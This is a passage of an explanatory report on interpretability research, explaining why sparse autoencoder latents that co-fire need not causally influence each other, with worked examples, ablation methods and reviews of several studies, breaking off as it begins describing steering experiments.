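# Co-activation versus causal interaction between sparse autoencoder latents

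## What latents are, and what it means for them to co-fire or to interact

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by examining the numbers inside it. In a language model, these numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's internal state using a few active units from a very large set. They call these units latents, and many latents respond to something a person can name. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) lists latents for the word "panic" and for mentions of Estonia in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI.

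A dictionary, the full set of latents for one place in the model, can have millions of entries, so researchers draw graphs to show how the latents relate. Some graphs connect latents that are often active together (co-activation, or co-firing). Others connect two latents when changing one changes the other (causal interaction). Both kinds look the same, with latents as dots and strengths on the lines between them, so readers can easily mistake a co-firing graph for a map of causal interactions in the model.

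### The model underneath

A transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

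x′ = x + attention(x, and the vectors at all earlier tokens)

x at the next layer = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention adds information from earlier tokens, but never later ones, to the vector at each token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Since both parts only add to the vector, its value at any depth is the sum of everything the earlier parts have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

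### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the vector x at one place in the model, often the residual stream after a particular layer, and breaks it into latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, here in simplified letters:

p = E(x − m) + t

z = ReLU(p), or z = TopK(p)

x̂ = Dz + m

x = x̂ + ε

Each row of the encoder matrix E is a direction for one latent. To compute a latent's score, the encoder subtracts a learned offset m from the vector, takes the dot product of the result with the latent's row, and adds a learned bias t. A selection rule turns scores into activations by keeping some and setting the rest to zero. ReLU keeps every positive score, TopK keeps the k largest, and JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent. A latent fires on a token when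 its activation there is above zero.

The decoder matrix D has one column per latent, and each column is also a direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its latent's activation, and ε is the reconstruction error. Training makes ε small. The ReLU version also needs a penalty on the total activation to keep most latents inactive, whereas TopK fixes the number of active latents. The public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, keep 16 of their 32,768 latents at each position (Li, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*).

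As a toy example, let x = (3, 1) and m = 0. Latent 1 has direction (1, 0) and no bias, latent 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −2, and latent 3 has direction (0, −1) and no bias. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder share directions. The scores are 3, 0.6 and −1. Under ReLU, latents 1 and 2 fire, the reconstruction is 3·(1, 0) + 0.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (3.36, 0.48), and the error is (−0.36, 0.52). Under TopK with k = 1, only latent 1 fires, and the error is (0, 1).

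Errors in real dictionaries can be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of circuits in several small models, found that the variance Gemma 2 2B's dictionaries failed to explain on the test prompts ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. A graph of latents leaves out anything the model does with this unexplained part unless the graph has extra nodes for the error.

A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, which the language model does not need in order to run. The latents also depend on the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two dictionaries for GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents pointed in directions unlike those of any latent in the smaller one.

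That is one reason some authors distinguish "latent" from "feature". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for the learned component and "feature" for the property of the model that the component may capture. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, calls the learned units themselves features. This report uses both words for the learned unit, but usually "latent".

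### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder and a different training target. It reads the vector x′ that enters an MLP and learns to predict what the MLP will output:

z = ReLU(Ex′ + t)

MLP(x′) ≈ Dz + m

A transcoder's loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs, plus the same kind of sparsity penalty a sparse autoencoder uses. A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, which leaves the thousands of MLP neurons between one state and the next unexplained. A transcoder approximates the MLP itself, so each of its latents has an input direction before the MLP and an output direction after it. Transcoder latents seem about as interpretable as autoencoder latents. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents of each type from Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the autoencoder.

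Attribution graphs trace a model's computation on a single prompt, and their nodes are transcoder latents. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. On the order of a hundred of these latents are active at each token position.

### Co-firing and how to measure it

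Two latents co-fire when both are active on the same token or, more loosely, somewhere in the same stretch of text. Researchers define "active" differently. Balcells and colleagues count a latent as active when it reaches at least 20% of its highest activation over 17.5 million tokens. They use a relative cutoff because these maxima vary so much that, under a fixed one, some latents might never count as active and others nearly always would. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, use a fixed cutoff of 1 and count two latents as co-firing if both exceed it within the same block of 256 tokens.

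The choice of window changes which pairs co-fire. A latent for opening brackets and a latent for closing brackets would often fire in the same block but almost never on the same token. Wide windows also include pairs that co-fire at the token level. The toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts co-occurrence within whole documents, and some of its pairs fire mostly on the same token or on neighbouring ones. This happens either because both latents represent one concept under poor labels or because one rare token activates both. The toolkit's developers treat such pairs as trivial and filter them out.

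Raw counts favour latents that fire all the time, so researchers convert them into a score. Suppose that in N tokens (or blocks) latent A fires a times, latent B fires b times, and both fire together c times. The Jaccard similarity is the share of cases with either latent active in which both are:

J = c / (a + b − c)

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

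φ = (Nc − ab) / √( a(N − a) · b(N − b) )

Its numerator is zero exactly when the latents fire together as often as chance would have it. Three invented pairs, each over 10,000 tokens, show how the measures can part ways:

| Pair | A fires | B fires | Both fire | Jaccard | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare latents that often coincide | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Frequent, independent latents | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0 |
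| A fires only where B does | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Jaccard gives the frequent pair the same score as the rare one, although the latents in the frequent pair are unrelated. This can happen in practice, since trained dictionaries contain latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses φ to test whether a new training method yields cleaner latents, and argues that changes in firing rate alone cannot change φ. This is true of independent latents, whose φ is zero at any firing rate, but not in general. In the last row, A never fires without B, yet φ is only 0.30, and it would fall to 0.20 if B fired on 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000. φ can reach 1 only when both latents fire equally often.

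### Interaction, defined by intervention

All of these counts come from watching the model run. To learn whether A influences B, a researcher has to change A. Latent A influences latent B on a given text if setting A's activation by hand, with the text itself unchanged, changes B's activation. With the "do" notation that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, take from the statistics of causation, the size of the influence is

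B(text | do(A = v)) − B(text)

where v is the value the researcher imposes. The most common choice is zero, and the operation is then called an ablation.

Latents are not parts of the model, so the researcher first has to insert them into its computation. In the procedure from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the researcher runs the model on the text, encodes the residual stream at the chosen layer and stores the error ε. Replacing the original vector with Dz + m + ε changes nothing, because the two are equal. The researcher then sets A's entry in z to zero and runs the remaining layers. ε stays fixed, so the edit removes only A's contribution. To see how B changed, the researcher encodes the altered vector at a later layer with that layer's own dictionary.

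Ablating latent A subtracts its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation, from the residual stream. Ablating an inactive latent therefore does nothing, and an ablation measures A's influence only on tokens where A fires. Balcells and colleagues accordingly define the causal effect between latents in adjacent layers as the average change in the later latent when the earlier one is ablated, over inputs where both fire. They also state that none of their co-firing measures can establish a causal effect.

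Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value, since it may not be neutral for the model. Some researchers instead use the latent's average value or its value on a contrasting prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that the choice often matters little. Its accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for individual neurons, but the comparison did not include latents. Under TopK, a small intervention can also change which latents the later dictionary selects.

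A can also affect B directly or through a third latent, and simply ablating A gives the total of both effects. To isolate the direct effect, the researcher holds the intermediate values at their original levels. If the researcher uses a metric of the model's output instead of B, the same subtraction gives A's indirect effect, the quantity used to find sparse feature circuits.

Suvorikova and colleagues use "causal" in another sense. Their causal similarity compares the changes in the model's output from removing each of two latents, so two latents can score high even if neither affects the other. When the model's output depends linearly on the vector, causal similarity equals the latents' activation similarity, a co-firing measure, multiplied by the similarity of their output directions, so it can never exceed the activation similarity.

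### Which pairs can interact at all

Two latents of the same dictionary at the same token cannot influence each other, because the encoder computes their activations in parallel from the same vector. In the toy case above, latent 2's activation is 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 − 2 = 0.6, which does not depend on latent 1's activation. Setting latent 1 to zero changes the vector that the next layer receives from (3, 1) to (0, 1), but latent 2's activation has already been computed by then.

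Ablating a latent can, however, change a latent's activation in the next layer. Suppose latent 4 belongs to the next layer's dictionary, with direction (1, 0) and a bias of −1, and suppose the layer in between adds nothing at this token. Ablating latent 1 lowers latent 4's score from 2 to −1 and its activation from 2 to 0, so latent 1 influences latent 4.

A careless experiment can show a false interaction between latents. If the researcher feeds the edited vector (0, 1) through the first dictionary again, latent 2's score comes out as −1.2 and the latent appears to switch off. The score fell because the researcher moved the vector along latent 1's direction, which overlaps with latent 2's, and not because of any computation in the model. TopK creates a similar false link, because removing the strongest latent and selecting again lets another latent into the top k.

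Latent A can influence latent B only if B comes later in the computation, at the same token or a later one. Two latents from the same layer's dictionary can't influence each other even at different tokens, because attention can carry an effect from one token to the other only after that layer's latents have been computed. The same is true of a single layer's transcoder latents, which all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, each latent's inputs come only from earlier layers, at the same or earlier positions.

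A latent can also affect another latent in the same layer when researchers train dictionaries at several places inside that layer. Marks and colleagues have separate dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Their circuits can contain an edge from a residual-stream latent to an MLP-output latent of the same layer, since the MLP lies between the two. The possible effects within a layer depend on the model's design. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP work in parallel, so the attention output has no effect on the MLP output of the same layer.

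When a model generates text, a latent can change which token the model produces. That token becomes part of the input, where it can activate any latent in any layer, including the first latent's own layer. Holding the text fixed also rules out this kind of interaction.

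## Why latents can fire together without influencing each other

Two latents can fire together without either affecting the other if they have a common cause, meaning something in the input or earlier in the model that makes both fire. Suppose latent A comes from a model's layer 5 dictionary and latent B from its layer 6 dictionary, so A is early enough to influence B. In 10,000 tokens of text, a condition C, such as the token being a number, holds on 200. A fires on 180 of those 200 tokens and on 20 of the other 9,800, and B fires at the same rates. C is their common cause, and the two latents are independent given C, so on a token where C holds, learning that A fired makes B no more likely.

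Both latents fire on 0.9 × 0.9 × 200 = 162 of the tokens with C, and they almost never coincide elsewhere. Two unrelated latents with these firing rates would share about 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 tokens. The scores come out high:

J = 162 / (200 + 200 − 162) = 0.68

φ = (10,000 · 162 − 200 · 200) / (200 · 9,800) = 0.81

A co-occurrence graph would have a heavily weighted edge between latents A and B. But if a researcher ablates A throughout the text, B still fires on 200 tokens, because its activation depends only on C.

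The same counts could also arise if A caused B to fire on 162 of A's 200 tokens, and B fired independently of A on 38 of the other 9,800, a rate of 0.39%. Without A, B would fire at that rate across all 10,000 tokens, or on about 39 of them.

| Mechanism | A fires | B fires | Both fire | B fires after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C causes both | 200 | 200 | 162 | 200 |
| A drives B | 200 | 200 | 162 | about 39 |

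No score computed from the first three columns can separate the two rows. More text doesn't help, because neither row's scores change with sample size. When Balcells and colleagues raised their sample from 10 million tokens to 100 million, the average correlation between latents changed by only 0.00019, so the association was already well measured. Activation strengths have the same problem as yes-or-no firing, because a common cause can vary in strength too.

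If ablating A changes B, then A influences B, but finding no change in B is weaker evidence that A has no influence. If a second latent fires on the same tokens as A and can activate B by itself, removing A changes nothing, and the result looks like the first row of the table. Balcells and colleagues note this limitation of their ablation check, which removed one latent at a time.

### Where common causes come from

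The simplest common cause is a shared token. In early layers many latents each respond to a single token, as Li and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, and any two latents for the same token will fire together however the model uses them. Their labels can hide the shared token. Balcells and colleagues list a layer-3 latent whose automatic label describes names followed by a country or position, and a layer-4 latent labelled as the word "aur". The two have a correlation of 0.998, and the text that activates them most shows that both respond to "aur".

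Latents that respond to the same token can also appear to compute a logical function. For a layer-2 latent that fires on mentions of Estonia, the same study found two layer-1 latents, one for the Baltic region and one mostly for Estonian places, that were each active on at least 99.9% of the tokens where the layer-2 latent fired. This resembles an AND gate, in which the model combines two conditions into a third, but the same pattern would appear if all three latents simply responded to the word "Estonia".

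The problem is worse on short prompts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, build a graph for each prompt from the most active latents at each token. They connect two latents in adjacent layers when the correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens exceeds 0.9. A typical prompt is three short sentences about capital cities followed by an unfinished fourth. If two latents each fire only on the same single token, their correlation is exactly 1 whatever their activation values, because one list of activations is a multiple of the other. So a latent specific to the word "China" gets an edge to every latent in the next layer that is equally specific to it. Deng and colleagues also drop latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, which removes generic latents but keeps the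 rare ones most likely to share a single token. They tested their graphs by ablating whole connected groups, so their experiments do not establish whether any one edge reflects causal influence.

Interventions can show that latents active on the same token work separately. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". On the token "36", one latent responds to the final digit 6 and another to the rough size of the number. The token activates both. When the researchers suppressed the final-digit latent, activity also fell in the later latents that compute the last digit of the sum. The latents that estimate the sum's size were mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. In such tests, the researchers kept attention patterns fixed at their original values, so they would have missed any influence that works by changing where the model attends.

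A document's subject or type is a broader common cause of co-firing. Li and colleagues grouped the latents of one layer-12 dictionary by how often they fired within the same 256 tokens, using 50,000 documents. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. Because all the latents come from one dictionary, none can influence another on a fixed text, so the groups reflect co-firing without interaction.

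Some latents also stay on for long stretches of text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) tests how much of the similarity between a model's activations at different tokens these latents explain. Subtracting a persistent latent's direction significantly reduced this similarity. The drop was smaller when the comparison started from a token outside the stretch where the latent fired. Removing all the active latents still left some similarity, which the paper attributes to imperfect reconstruction.

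When latents stay active over many consecutive tokens, the usual comparison with chance is less reliable because it treats tokens as independent draws. Suppose there are 50 passages of 200 tokens, and two unrelated latents are each active throughout one randomly chosen passage and nowhere else. There is a 1 in 50 chance that both are active in the same passage, in which case they co-fire on all 200 tokens and both J and φ equal 1. Otherwise they never co-fire. On average they share 4 tokens, exactly what chance predicts, but among 1,000 such latents about 10,000 pairs would have J and φ equal to 1. Balcells and colleagues warn that a correlation based on fewer than about ten shared tokens may be spurious, but in this example even 200 shared tokens result from a single coincidence.

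C can also be a latent inside the model. If a layer-3 latent feeds both A and B, ablating it in the opening example would cut each of them from 200 tokens to about 20, while ablating A would still leave B untouched. Attribution graphs contain this pattern. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues had a small 18-layer model abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", three latents fired on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts, and all three fed the same set of later latents. Those shared sources are enough reason for the later latents to fire together. Conditioning on the common cause would reveal this pattern, but researchers can only do that for causes the dictionary has captured, and some may be in the reconstruction error.

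Finally, training may spread one concept over several latents. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of scientific abstracts. Within a single autoencoder, they found "families" in which a frequently active parent latent covers a broad subject and several rarer child latents cover parts of it. A parent and child fire together because both respond to the same abstract.

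Latents can also fire together when a group of them represents a concept that varies continuously, such as a date or a colour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a regime in which a fixed group of latents covers such a concept and consistently fires together. To find these groups, the paper fits an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, in which a coupling J measures how strongly two latents go together after accounting for the rest of the population. The paper calls these couplings direct interactions, but they are direct only in the statistical sense, since the latents all belong to one dictionary.

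Splitting can also hide a relation, because two latents may rarely fire together when the dictionary has divided one job between them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can build the S direction into the "short" latent and leave the general one inactive on that word, which saves an active unit. Ameisen and colleagues found a milder version when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single latent fired on all twelve, although many latents push the model towards particular next words.

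### A direction carried unchanged to the next layer

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a direction written at layer 2 is still there at layer 3 unless something cancels it. If the dictionaries at both layers have a latent for that direction, the two latents will fire on nearly the same tokens. Balcells and colleagues call such latents "passed through". Their example is a chain of six latents for "panic" in GPT-2 small, one in each layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between latents in adjacent layers.

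This case differs from a common cause because ablating one latent does affect the other. In the toy example of the previous section, ablating latent 1 switched off latent 4 in the next layer, although the layer between them had added nothing. That counts as a causal interaction, but the model has computed nothing new, since both latents respond to the same value at two depths. To distinguish a passed-through latent from one that the layer computed from other latents, a researcher can delete everything the layer's attention and MLP added at that token. Only the passed-through latent will still fire.

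Balcells and colleagues grant that correlated latents could fire through unrelated mechanisms, but think it more plausible that the later one fires because of the earlier one. For adjacent layers they are probably right, largely because the residual stream passes vectors from one layer to the next. A correct causal edge may therefore reflect only this pass-through.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) try to sort these cases in Gemma 2 2B. For a latent in the residual stream after a layer, they look for the most similar decoder direction in each of the dictionaries for the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A close match only in the earlier residual stream suggests that the latent was already there, or "translated". If the MLP or attention output also has a close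 match, the layer probably "processed" the latent. If only the MLP or attention output has one, the latent may be "newborn".

The matches were tested on 35 texts, with five random tokens from each. At each token, the matching earlier latent's contribution was subtracted to see whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest. When the later latent had several active predecessors, removing one of them caused a smaller drop in its activation. The influence is real, but for translated latents it follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Subtracting a vector must lower the score of any latent that reads nearly the same direction, so a successful deactivation does not show that the layer computed anything.

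Estimates differ on how common pass-through is. Laptev and colleagues found that after layer 18 of Gemma's 26 layers, fewer new latents appeared and most came from the layer before. In GPT-2, Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of the latents at each layer appeared or disappeared there, rising to 80% in the later layers. The two studies used different models and also matched latents differently. The GPT-2 study required a correlation of 0.95, a threshold the team chose by judging whether pairs of labels seemed to mean the same thing, while the Gemma study required only that the closest match be active. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained one autoencoder on all layers, so that a persisting direction could keep the same latent. Over ten million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any single prompt, most latent activations were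 confined to one layer.

Latents may fire together without influencing each other partly because their directions change from layer to layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder whose latents read from and write to several layers and may have a different direction in each. Most directions were far more stable across layers than expected by chance, yet they still shifted substantially, even in layers where the latent remained strong. A related experiment suggests why. A single MLP appeared to relay many latents without nonlinear change but along a different direction, so the layer does some rewriting even though the content stays the same.

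Repeated latents also make a graph larger. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which latents 1 and 2 persist over five layers and combine to form latent 3, which is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries would list thirteen latents, and most of the arrows between them would run from a latent to the same latent in a later layer. A crosscoder would ideally list three. Ameisen and colleagues found this kind of repetition when they gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen latents, which cross-layer transcoders collapsed into latents at layer 1. The collapsed graph is easier to read, but it omits interactions that appeared in the longer one, where Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent and latents for the city and the country then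 reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the model itself works this way, its repeated latents contribute to the computation instead of only carrying information forward.

### Influence without co-firing

Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a latent A can activate another latent B several words later. A's direct effect on B's score through an attention head is the product of three numbers: A's activation, the weight the head puts on A's token, and the strength of the head's link from A's decoder direction to B's encoder direction. Suppose A fires with activation 4 on a name, a head at a later token gives that name a weight of 0.5, and the link has strength 0.6. A then adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 to B's score at the later token. If B's bias is −1 and nothing else contributes, B fires with activation 0.2, but it would not fire without A.

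If this happens 100 times in 10,000 tokens, with A firing on the name and B on a later word, each latent fires on 100 tokens but they never fire on the same one. Their Jaccard similarity is 0 and φ is −0.01, although ablating A would silence B completely. Counting co-activation over blocks of 256 tokens would detect the pair, but it would also bring back every pair that merely fires in the same kind of document. Counting at a fixed distance works only if the distance between A and B is constant, and in ordinary text it varies.

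Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has direct edges from latents on the earlier "Sally" to latents at the end that push the model to say "Sally". An intervention on the acronym prompt tested edges of this kind. Suppressing the latents for one word in the organisation's name also suppressed the latents that promote that word's first letter later, where the model writes the acronym.

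Inhibition can also produce influence without co-firing, since a latent that silences another will rarely or never fire with it. Ameisen and colleagues point to a circuit of this kind that a companion study found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it replies that it has no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" latents drives the second reply. They receive input from latents that fire on any prompt in conversation format, so they are on by default. Latents for known people and known answers switch them off or turn them down.

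When the researchers turned up the known-answer latents on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they turned these latents down on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes answered with words expressing uncertainty. The evidence has gaps, since the interventions had to be strong compared with the latents' normal activations, and switching on the "unknown name" latents in the Jordan prompt did not by itself make the model decline to answer.

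Suppression can also be partial. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he did not write. Known-answer latents were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. When the researchers reduced their activity far enough, the "can't answer" latents became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

Co-firing counts barely reveal even complete inhibition. Suppose a "can't answer" latent would fire by default on 200 of 10,000 tokens, but a known-entity latent fires on 150 of those tokens and no others, and completely suppresses it there. The "can't answer" latent then fires on only 50 tokens, and the two never fire together. Ablating the known-entity latent would raise the "can't answer" latent's count from 50 tokens to 200. But φ is only −0.009, because two unrelated latents this rare would share fewer than one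 token on average, and about half of such pairs would share none.

In Balcells and colleagues' data, at least 86% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer in 10 million tokens, so it is hard to tell a pair in which one latent inhibits the other from the billions of pairs that don't interact. They also set every similarity below 0.1 to zero, which discards all negative correlations. A filter that keeps only the weights between latents that co-fire also loses inhibitory weights, because inhibited pairs rarely fire together.

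An intervention can reveal inhibition only if the researcher looks at silent latents. Balcells and colleagues' measure of causal effect covers only inputs where both latents fire, so it misses every token where one latent completely suppresses the other. Attribution graphs also show only active latents by default, so they omit suppressed ones. For the "can't answer" case, the researchers found the missing latents by comparing a prompt about a known person with one about an unknown person and keeping the latents that fired on at least one of them. This method requires guessing which prompts to compare. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search for silent latents that would start firing if just one other latent were ablated.

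## The case for building graphs from co-firing

The problems in the previous section matter most to someone who reads a co-firing graph as a map of causal interactions between latents. Many of the researchers who build these graphs only want to find groups of latents that belong together, and they think counting how often latents co-fire is a good way to do that.

One reason to build graphs from co-firing is that it takes less compute than measuring causal influence. A single run of the model over a body of text gives the co-firing rate of every pair of latents in a dictionary, about 134 million pairs for 16,384 latents. To measure influence by ablation, a researcher has to rerun the later layers once for each latent that fires in the text, and a long document activates many latents. Deng and colleagues add that attribution graphs can contain hundreds of densely connected latents, which someone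 then has to sort into groups by hand.

Counting co-firing also doesn't require choosing a task. Causal graphs usually start from a behaviour that interests the researcher, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, object that this assumes a model divides up its computations the way people divide up tasks. They prefer to find the units that a model repeatedly uses together across millions of texts before asking what those units do.

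The strongest claim is that the groups affect the model's computation, so ablating or amplifying one changes the output predictably. Only some of the studies test this claim.

### Lobes in a dictionary

Li and colleagues used co-firing to map a whole dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. On an average token, 41 of these latents fire. The researchers scored each pair of latents by φ, based on the 256-token blocks in which both fired, and then applied spectral clustering, which cuts a graph into a chosen number of groups while trying to keep strongly linked nodes together. This produced the groups for code and mathematics and for English prose described in the previous section.

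They tested whether latents that fire together also point in similar directions. The clustering had not used directions, so a match was not guaranteed. In one test, they clustered the latents again using only the similarity of their decoder directions, then measured how well the two groupings agreed using adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance. The result was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave. In the other test, they trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's co-firing group from its direction and checked it on latents it had not seen. The result was 74 standard deviations above what random directions gave. Of the five co-firing measures they tried, φ produced the best match, though all five found the group for code and mathematics.

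These figures rule out chance but do not measure how closely the two groupings match. With thousands of latents, shuffled labels give almost the same score every time, so the standard deviation is tiny. If it were 0.0001, a score of 0.095 would be 950 standard deviations from zero, even though identical groupings would score 1.

Li and colleagues call the groups "functional lobes", by analogy with brain regions such as the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex is named for what it does, whereas a lobe is a set of latents that tend to fire in the same documents, which is how Li and colleagues define "functionally related". The labels also come from firing patterns. The team ran another 10,000 documents through the model, noted which lobe had the largest share of its latents active in each block of text, and tallied the results by document type. The "code and math" lobe is therefore the set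 of latents most active on code and mathematics. The team did not ablate it to test whether the model became worse at either.

The paper leaves open why latents that fire together should point in similar directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a possible reason from a much simpler network. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained an autoencoder to compress that list into a few hundred numbers and then recover it. Each word i gets a direction wᵢ in the compressed space, and the network's score for the word is

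|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, the sum runs over all other words j, and bᵢ is a learned bias. The older view of such networks treats the sum as noise. But suppose "December" and "Christmas" each have a squared length of 0.7 and a dot product of 0.3, with no bias. When both words are present, each scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which is exactly right. The overlap also saves weight, since the two squared lengths add up to 1.4, whereas two separate directions of full length would need 2. The cost comes when only "December" is present, because "Christmas" then scores 0.3 when it should score 0. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove small errors of this kind.

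In the experiments, related words formed clusters when the compressed space had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language model training. If language models behave similarly, both the co-firing and the similar directions that Li and colleagues found may come from which words and topics appear together in text. The match would then be real, but it would not be independent evidence that a lobe performs a function.

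### Groups that are easier to read than their members

In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) argue that some latents are best interpreted as a group, and that co-firing shows which ones. This claim does not depend on the latents influencing one another. Working with GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, they counted two latents as co-firing only when both were active on the same token, and weighted the edges between latents by Jaccard similarity. They then deleted weak edges until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. For each group, they collected texts that activated it and plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

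One group in layer 0 of GPT-2 small has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth that co-fires with them. Their activations form rings when plotted together, with the days in order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already found a circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, where they used sparse autoencoders to look for multidimensional concepts. Clarke and colleagues found that the eighth latent separates one of the rings from the others. It looks like another "Tuesday" latent on its own, but it fires alongside the latent for any day when the token has no space before it, for example when a line begins with "Monday". A label based on its strongest examples would leave this out.

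A group in layer 12 of Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". One latent is active in every case, and others indicate the quantity. The "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent for "many of", but weaker for "almost all of". A third group, in GPT-2, responds to the word "how". Clear questions activate one latent most, sentences about degree ("how difficult this issue is") activate another, and ambiguous fragments such as "how I train you" activate both.

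Latents in these groups belong to a single dictionary and fire on the same token, so they cannot influence one another. The shared token is a common cause of their firing, but this is not a problem for Clarke and colleagues, who describe how a dictionary represents a word rather than how the model computes with it.

Their evidence has other limits. They picked the examples by looking through the groups for ones that made sense, and the groups tended to make less sense in Gemma than in GPT-2. Some groups also lack obvious members. A Gemma group for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one", although the dictionary has a latent that responds most strongly to "one". The GPT-2 group for months is missing the latent for May, which is isolated in the graph.

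The groups also depend on the size of the dictionary. Across seven dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 49,152 latents, co-firing became rarer and the groups smaller as the dictionary grew. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary might need separate "red" and "circle" latents to represent a red circle, while a large one could have a single "red circle" latent. They accept that some of their groups may therefore reveal nothing about how the model itself combines concepts.

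They also seem to have become less sure that groups are necessary. Two months earlier, in the talk *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) said that only some co-firing latents could be interpreted individually. The later post reports that latents in these groups remain largely interpretable one at a time, with exceptions such as the weekday group. The talk's title plays on a neuroscience slogan about connections between brain cells strengthening when the cells are active together. Collecting co-firing counts doesn't strengthen any connections, because the model's weights are fixed.

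### Steering a model with co-firing groups

Deng and colleagues' paper is the strongest evidence for this approach because they intervene on their groups. They call the groups "causal semantic modules" in the title. An earlier version, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered only questions about countries.

The full study uses three tasks. Gemma 2 2B must name the capital, currency or main language of ten countries, translate eleven English words into Spanish, French and German, and apply five transformations, such as past tense or antonym, to eight verbs. Every question combines a concept (China) with a relation (capital city). The unmodified model answers all of them correctly.

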